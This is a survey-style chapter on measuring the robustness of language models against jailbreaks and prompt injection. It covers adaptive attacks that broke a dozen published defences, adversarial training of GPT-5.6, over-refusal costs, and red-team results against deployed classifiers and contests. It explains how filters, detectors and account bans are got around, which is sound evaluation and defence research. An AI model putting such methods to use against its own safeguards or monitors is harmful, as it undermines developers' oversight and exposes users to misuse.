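| Description of the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, very specific 17.3% |
| Examples of attacks or harms | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of target. In a statistical model of the results, a typical change of target model multiplied those odds by 1.31, compared with 1.24 for a typical change in the kind of harm. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model, first as the attacker and then as a target, and found the same main patterns.

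The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than those of the other features. The five original texts differed in whether they included them, so other differences between the texts could explain the result. More detailed instructions also change the task. When the instructions were narrowed from physical harm in general to a specific kind, the success rate on GLM-5.2, the largest open target, fell from 13.9% to 5.1%. The narrower instructions probably led to requests that the model was more likely to recognise and refuse. The experiment used no human red-teamers, who may respond to instructions differently.

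The results show that a low success rate for one kind of harm can reflect both how the instructions described that harm and how well the model resists it. Feffer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish their instructions, or to describe their main features if the full text could help attackers.

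## Testing defences against attackers that adapt

Developers often test a new defence with prompts that worked on earlier models. This is a static test, because the attacks stay the same whatever the defence is. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps revising attacks against it until one succeeds or the budget runs out. A defence can block almost every attack in a static test and still fail an adaptive one.

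### Why old attacks make an easy test

OpenAI's results show how much static and adaptive tests can differ. One of its static tests hides known prompt injections in the output of connectors, the tools through which a model reads services such as email. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, lists GPT-5.1 as resisting 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 97.1% and GPT-5.5 100%. Yet Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because recent models score so close to the maximum.

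A test that uses a fixed list of attacks may measure little more than whether the model has learned that list, because developers can train on those attacks or similar ones. Real attackers can also make far more attempts than a list contains and can learn from each failure. For example, Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to resist prompts found by Rainbow Teaming, but a new Rainbow Teaming search still found prompts that worked.

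A fixed list can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. The static jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI points out, the earlier models were bound to do worse. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, independently of each other. On a list of only the prompts that broke the first model, the first has an ASR of 100% and the second 10%, although they are equally robust.

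Researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Nasr and colleagues report that leading conferences kept accepting defences that other researchers then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Adding a detector did not solve the problem, because an attacker could search for an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples failed too. Searching for new attacks on the current model throughout training did help, but it protected the model only against the types of alteration that the search covered.

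### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model researchers had forgotten this experience. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose from four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient search, GCG, which they used on only one defence.
- An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. It had no safety training and received the section of the original paper that explains how the defence works. It made five attempts per session, saw the target's output and a score after each, and had 32 sessions for each test case.
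- An evolutionary search of up to 800 queries, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks. Like Rainbow Teaming, it used a version of MAP-Elites to keep different kinds of promising attack.
- The more than 500 participants in their online contest, who could watch what the target did after each submission.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they had not merely fooled the scoring system.

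Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the model's input. Spotlighting marks off parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence, RPO, uses gradients to find a prompt that protects against jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning broke this defence on 98% of HarmBench requests, and GCG broke it on 96%.

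Training-based defences change the model itself. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions in untrusted data, and Circuit Breakers trains it to resist jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers. AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues' coding agents later used MetaSecAlign's weights to break it in all 50 of their cases.

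Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious inputs or outputs. The search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded 71% of the time against a fourth filter, PIGuard.

The last family of defences relies on information the attacker is not supposed to have. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of injection. The reinforcement-learning attacker still made the protected system perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as for an undefended system. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the untrusted text. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the search succeeded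 76% of the time when the attacker model didn't know about this check and 95% of the time when it had full details.

The table gives the search results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Tasks completed" measures how often the agent does its ordinary work, and the fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Added defence | Tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Median queries to first success |
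|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON would look perfect if they were tested only against the fixed attack. That attack also never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but the search succeeded against that model in 75% of cases. GPT-5 Mini was still the hardest of the four models to attack, with success rates between 47% and 81% depending on the defence. The test set contained only 80 cases, so small differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the 71% attack success rate against PIGuard runs from about 60% to 80%.

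### How much the attackers' advantages matter

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence is not secure if a group of GPUs can beat it in a day. Developers may still care how much a defence slows attackers down, especially if they can ban accounts that keep trying.

The budget objection is weaker for the evolutionary search, which usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Its median number of queries to a first success ranged from 13 to 110 across all models and defences. Feedback gave the search a bigger advantage, because when it attacked a filter it received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. A commercial product does not have to reveal either.

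Some defences made attacks harder. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B whose fine-tuning raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, though a program can still make that many easily. In the human contest, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. But the contest figures are very noisy. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% of the time with it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had.

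Another objection is that Nasr and colleagues mostly tested the defences one at a time, while real systems combine several. However, they also ran the search against MetaSecAlign with each of seven other defences added. PIGuard helped most, lowering the ASR from 96% to 64% and raising the median from 37 queries to 93. Even so, most attacks still succeeded, and adding PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 73% to 38%.

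Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't rank the 12 defences, because they tested each one with the procedure from its original paper. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model print a chosen phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to get a harmful answer.

Nasr and colleagues did not test "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the study's scenarios. An agent with this protection chooses its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add new ones. Many tasks cannot be planned this way, because the agent has to read something, such as an email, to find out what to do next. The study is strong evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, but not against restrictions on what the agent can do.

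### Adversarial training, from R2D2 to GPT-5.6

Mazeika and colleagues applied the main lesson from image classifiers to language models in 2024. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of adversarial suffixes during fine-tuning. It repeatedly improves the suffixes with GCG against the current version of the model, and trains the model to refuse requests that contain them. Hu and colleagues later attacked the resulting version of Zephyr with a different optimizer and had more success than GCG, which suggests that the training had protected the model best against the kind of search it used.

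Circuit Breakers, from the same year, was meant to depend less on particular attacks. It trains a model so that its internal states become disordered when it starts to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. Nasr and colleagues still got around it with prompts, reaching a 100% attack success rate.

OpenAI has since tried adversarial training on a much larger scale. It added prompt injections written by GPT-Red to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of training to test whether the model had learned more than a list of attacks. They ranked one set of attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset in each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding.

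GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the best one. This is clear evidence of generalization, because the groups contained difficult attacks or unfamiliar settings. A substantial share of attacks still succeeded in some groups, although grading errors may account for part of that.

The next test reused the contest scenarios from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human red-teamers. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British and US government bodies. GPT-Red attacked several OpenAI models in an internal copy of the contest and could test its drafts on each of them. Its success rate fell with every new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI notes that the test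 left out the other safeguards around its products, so real attacks should be harder.

Wallace and colleagues also replayed the attacks that human contestants had written. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that the attack had failed.

Results for direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, were better still. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Across all of GPT-Red's direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05%.

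Indirect injections, which arrive in content such as emails and web pages, remained harder to stop. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI put their average success rate at 3.77% for Sol, the flagship version, and at 3.32% and 2.94% for the cheaper Terra and Luna. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that such a rate can produce many successes over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. That chance would be much lower if the failures were concentrated in a few scenarios.

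GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, continued this training and resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. If the attempts are again independent, an attacker who makes 50 would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

### A developer's attacker as examiner of its own defender

Neither contest test included an independent attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The human attacks came from outside OpenAI, but people wrote them in 2025 and could not revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

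GPT-Red's ability to adapt was also limited. It could revise a draft that failed, but its parameters came from training against GPT-5.5, earlier models and the defenders in its self-play runs, whereas Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker updated its parameters against each defence under test. A tougher test of GPT-5.6 would freeze the finished model and continue training GPT-Red against it. The result would be much more convincing if the attack success rate stayed near 4%.

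Even that would not reveal attacks that GPT-Red never generates. Suppose there are ten kinds of injection and the attacker can produce eight. Training can bring the attacker's success rate close to zero while the model remains defenceless against the other two, and running the same attacker for longer may not expose them. For example, attacks that require knowledge of a particular company's software could be missing from both the training and the test.

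OpenAI partly addressed this problem with Astra. Half of the prompts in its static jailbreak test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The attackers in its multi-turn test were also held out, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training. These tests give better evidence than tests that use only the training attacker. But attackers built by one company may rely on the same ideas and base models and miss the same weaknesses, so outside testers remain necessary. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra.

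A developer's own attacker can prove that a model has a weakness and measure whether a new version resists that attacker better than the previous version did. It can't put an upper limit on what a different attacker would achieve. Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to attack their own defences by hand as well, and to make it easy for others to try attacking them.

### Whether resistance to injections carries over to jailbreaks

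GPT-5.6 provides some evidence that gains on static tests do not automatically carry over to attackers that adapt. In a static test, the share of injections in search results and tool outputs that the model resisted rose from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a test with jailbreaks spread over several turns, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released that August, again reports jailbreak resistance comparable to that of recent predecessors.

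The jailbreak test could have missed a modest gain. The model passes only if none of n attempts produces unsafe help, so with many attempts a single grading mistake can turn a pass into a failure. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

Resisting injections and resisting jailbreaks may also require different skills. To resist an injection, a model has to work out whose instructions to follow, and it can usually ignore the injected text and finish the user's task. A jailbreak comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to help, so the model has to judge whether the requested content is dangerous. Learning to distrust commands in web pages gives it little practice at that. GPT-Red itself had less training on jailbreaks than on injections.

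Astra improved on both. OpenAI reports that it resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, in static tests and in long conversations, and credits new robustness training methods. Because those methods changed along with everything else, the improvement is not evidence that injection training helped against jailbreaks. A direct test would train two copies of one model, add injection attacks to the training of only one, and run the same adaptive jailbreak search on both.

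### The cost in refused requests and unfinished tasks

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Less extreme versions of this problem are common and are not visible from the ASR alone. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro results, PIGuard has the lowest ASR under search, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a filter.

Protect AI's filter reduced completed tasks by as much but gave less protection. It cut completed tasks by 47% and the success rate of the fixed attack by 50%, from 30% to 15%. Blocking about half of all inputs at random would have done roughly as well, though this comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The filter did even worse with Llama-3.3-70B, cutting completed tasks by about half but the fixed attack's success rate only from 35% to 31%.

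A low rate of false alarms can still affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. If 100 out of a million requests are attacks, it blocks 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Training can have a similar drawback if a model learns to refuse anything that resembles an attack. In their announcement of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues report that training did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities. They say they also tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and concluded that the model did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests. They give no figures, so outsiders can't judge how small an increase in over-refusal the tests could have detected.

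Some of GPT-5.6's other safeguards can get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI acknowledges this about its cybersecurity protections for Sol, which it says block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones.

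Plotting attack success rate (ASR) against the share of harmless requests refused is a good way to report robustness, provided that both measurements use the same version and settings of the system. Suppose defence A has an ASR of 10% and refuses 3% of harmless requests, while defence B has an ASR of 5% and refuses 12%. Neither is better on both measures. If B is a filter with an adjustable threshold, a tester can relax it until B also refuses 3%, then repeat the adaptive attack. If B's ASR rises to 14%, A is the better choice at that refusal rate. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters they tested would keep even their small advantage if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

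The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. Everyday questions are too easy, since almost no model refuses them. A useful set also includes requests that sound alarming but are safe, such as a programmer's question about killing a Python process, and legitimate work in sensitive fields such as medicine and computer security.

Tests of agents should also measure how often the agent finishes the user's task during an attack. An agent that stops work whenever it reads something suspicious would have a very low ASR for data theft, but anyone able to post a comment on a web page could stop it from doing its job.

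## What tests of released systems have found

Most of the tests described so far attacked a model alone or with one added defence. Someone who attacks a commercial assistant usually has to get past several defences, keep their account open, and use any weakness they find before the company fixes it. Tests of released systems measure the combined effect of these obstacles, although testers often can't tell which one stopped an attack.

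### Classifiers, bans and patches

OpenAI describes layers of protection: refusals learned in training, classifiers that check conversations, and later monitoring to detect and disrupt misuse. Anthropic releases one model with two levels of protection, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable has extra safeguards that keep it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak that works on the underlying model may therefore fail on Fable.

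Classifiers make a search harder because a prompt has to get past them as well as the model. When a classifier blocks a prompt, the search program gets no feedback beyond the block itself, much as with the yes-or-no judge in the "marigold" example.

Account monitoring makes searches that need many queries harder to carry out. A provider might overlook the 90 queries that PAIR makes per request, but hundreds of thousands of suspicious messages from one customer are hard to miss. If the provider bans the account, the attacker needs another one. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged the user as potentially high-risk, so an attacker using a flagged account would face a stricter version of the model than most people use.

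Patching shortens the useful life of a jailbreak. If a search costs $300 and the resulting jailbreak works for 30 days, the attacker pays $10 per day of access, but if the provider blocks it after one day, the attacker has paid $300 for that day. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't block jailbreaks this way, because users can leave out any filter and keep the old version.

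### Time to jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures robustness partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered harmful questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

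The best-known result in AISI's report compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert jailbroke the first system in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

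Two search times are very little data. Even if an expert had the same constant chance of success in each minute against both systems, the times would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of such comparisons. The second system required a new attack, while a known vulnerability had been enough for the first, and this is better evidence that the second was more robust. Seven hours is still less than one working day for an expert, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

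The improvement was also uneven. AISI found that some recent systems from other providers still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. That gap would make sense if a developer had built extra classifiers only for biology. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science exam and its resistance to attacks from an earlier public contest (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

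How long an expert needs to find a jailbreak depends on the expert's skill and access as well as on the target. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately. This helps a developer find weaknesses quickly, but a criminal without this help would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak.

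### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* has much more data on a single type of protection. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe classifiers that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three steps:

1. While the model writes, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of its internal activations. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so a single alarming word does not normally stop a reply.
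2. If the averaged score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. This happened for about 5.5% of real traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and decides whether to block the exchange.

The previous generation had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The new generation evaluates each reply together with its prompt, because a reply that is harmless after one prompt can be dangerous after another.

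Participants in a bounty programme attacked four versions of the system, trying to find one jailbreak that would get it to answer eight questions about these weapons. Language models graded the replies using detailed rubrics. An attack counted as high-risk if the system answered at least six of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Compute compared with previous generation | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
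|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. In the third system, the small first-stage classifier read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the total cost. The probe does the same job at almost no cost.

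There is weaker evidence that the final system is also harder to break. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payment rules between tests.

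Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But elsewhere they define the term as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The single high-risk attack may meet that definition, since it got answers to at least six of the eight.

Results for the third system depended heavily on who tested it. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues mention only in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

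To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, in which a system records what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The paper compares this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers in 2025, but the improvement over the previous generation is much smaller, since that generation flagged 0.073% when tested in this paper. The two intermediate systems flagged slightly less traffic than the final one.

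### An automated search against deployed classifiers

In February 2026, UK AISI announced a fully automated search that attacks classifiers using only whether each query was blocked. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports results against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The scores in the table measure how many specific technical details the replies contained, so they are not attack success rates.

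| Target | Queries used in the search | Cost | Average score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with some extra prompting |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. AISI compares the attack's success with an earlier human test of Constitutional Classifiers, which lasted more than 3,700 hours and produced one fully successful attack. That test was separate from the 1,736-hour one, so the new result does not directly show how well Anthropic's probe-based system would have resisted the attack.

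The low prices exclude most of the work the attack required. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The search also targeted only the classifiers. To get past the protected models' own refusals, AISI used a basic jailbreak found by a person, which it says is much easier to develop.

OpenAI also exempted AISI's accounts from bans. If a provider closed each account after 100 blocked queries, and half of the 660,000 queries in a search were blocked, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed defences against this attack.

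Later in 2026, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. Since then, AISI has mostly published red-team work on other problems, such as cheating by models and the reliability of the systems that monitor them.

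### What a cheap toolkit can find

Unlike AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI publishes a ranking of companies, based on an automated test that it ran in the same way on several companies' models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote a program to combine them. The program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

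The researchers sent these attacks through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces in June and July 2026. The test included 72 harmful requests for each of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least half of them. A second round used 24 new requests. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests in one domain.

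| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last column assumes random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. For Fable 5 and Sol, the figure is a statistical lower bound, since the test found no universal jailbreak of this kind and one may not exist. Expert guidance made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones.

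The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok 4.5. It describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, but the technical report requires success in only one domain. Even the expert-guided attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, though they had produced ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

The zero for biology may be partly due to the judge, which missed 24% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful. The true number of universal jailbreaks on the weaker models is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

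FAR.AI and AISI reached different results for some well-defended systems partly because they used different attackers. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while AISI's experts found one for its cyber safeguards. OpenAI may have improved those safeguards between the tests, but the toolkit also had a harder task because it tested only the 1,500 combinations and never used a target's replies to improve an attack. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive searches because of their cost, and acknowledge that such searches can be especially effective against the most robust systems.

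The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a larger automated test, but only on Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with four families of attack and 7,826 harmful goals. An earlier version, which covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, concluded that both resisted most attacks but had more remaining weaknesses than the overall figures suggested. Between versions, the researchers tightened the rule for confirming an apparent success from a majority of three judge models to at least four of five. Rechecking only the apparent successes removes false alarms but can't recover real successes that the first judge missed.

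### Public contests

The public prompt-injection contest that OpenAI later reused to test GPT-Red had 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues collected 271,588 different attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

In most scenarios, the hidden instructions had to make an agent take a specified harmful action and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a model judge scored the answer.

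Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low because they include every failed draft. Across all the models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that contestants formally submitted for judging. At least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

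Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. No attack that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. In earlier experiments with adversarial suffixes, attacks developed on resistant models also transferred better. The finding for Opus 4.5 is based on only 44 attacks.

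The researchers describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. They have good reason to, since contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers would often have to guess. But a skilled attacker could do better than the average contestant, and the concealment rule excluded some harmful results from the official rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, and the only model the researchers compared in both modes, Kimi K2, resisted somewhat better with reasoning on.

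### A fixed test of cyber misuse

In September 2026, Scale, a company that sells AI data and testing services, ran a fixed list of 1,849 prompts written by people on six models instead of holding a contest. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

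The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so on fewer than 16%, and the best two on fewer than 1%, or at most 18 replies. The ranking is useful for comparing how the models handle these prompts, but the test was static, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

The test also can't separate the effect of safety training from that of the protection around a closed model. For an open-weight model, even 44% may understate the risk, since a user can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Oathout and colleagues argue that closed models shouldn't refuse every question about hacking, because most people who ask are developers, students or defenders, and attackers can turn to a more permissive model. They also recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, which a list of single prompts cannot do.

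### What developers report about their own systems

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, using many more queries and switching individual safeguards on or off. They also choose which results to publish.

OpenAI has used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks that its classifiers should cover. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol, even for cyber misuse. Sol's classifiers may have stopped many attacks that the model itself would not have refused, or OpenAI's jailbreaks may be stronger than FAR.AI's. A refusal rate for the model alone can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work on Astra, then runs its newest attacker models against it.

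Anthropic's system cards divide the tests by type of use. One card's table of contents lists tests of harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations, malicious use of agents, and prompt injection by outside red-teamers, adaptive attackers and participants in a live bounty programme. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that attackers had their lowest success rate so far against that model on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the public contest.

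The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injections against Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more secure.

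Few developers publish enough to compare such figures. In early 2026, VentureBeat reviewed what three developers disclosed about prompt injection. Only one had published success rates for different numbers of attempts, up to 200, or results with and without safeguards. VentureBeat also cites an outside test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. The rise can't be attributed to persistence alone, because the longer conversations also used a different kind of attack.

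Outside tests provide some of the missing information for Google. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weaker models in FAR.AI's jailbreak comparison. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the contest's successful injections, which worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results suggest that Google's models have become more resistant to old injections but remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. Neither test covers Gemini 4.

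Testers and developers often withhold the evidence that would settle disagreements. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Publishing a working prompt could help criminals, so AISI keeps its attack strings and code private, and FAR.AI gives its unredacted report only to companies, governments and established researchers who ask for it. Other readers have to rely on the testers' description of what the attack achieved and can't check whether it still works after a patch.
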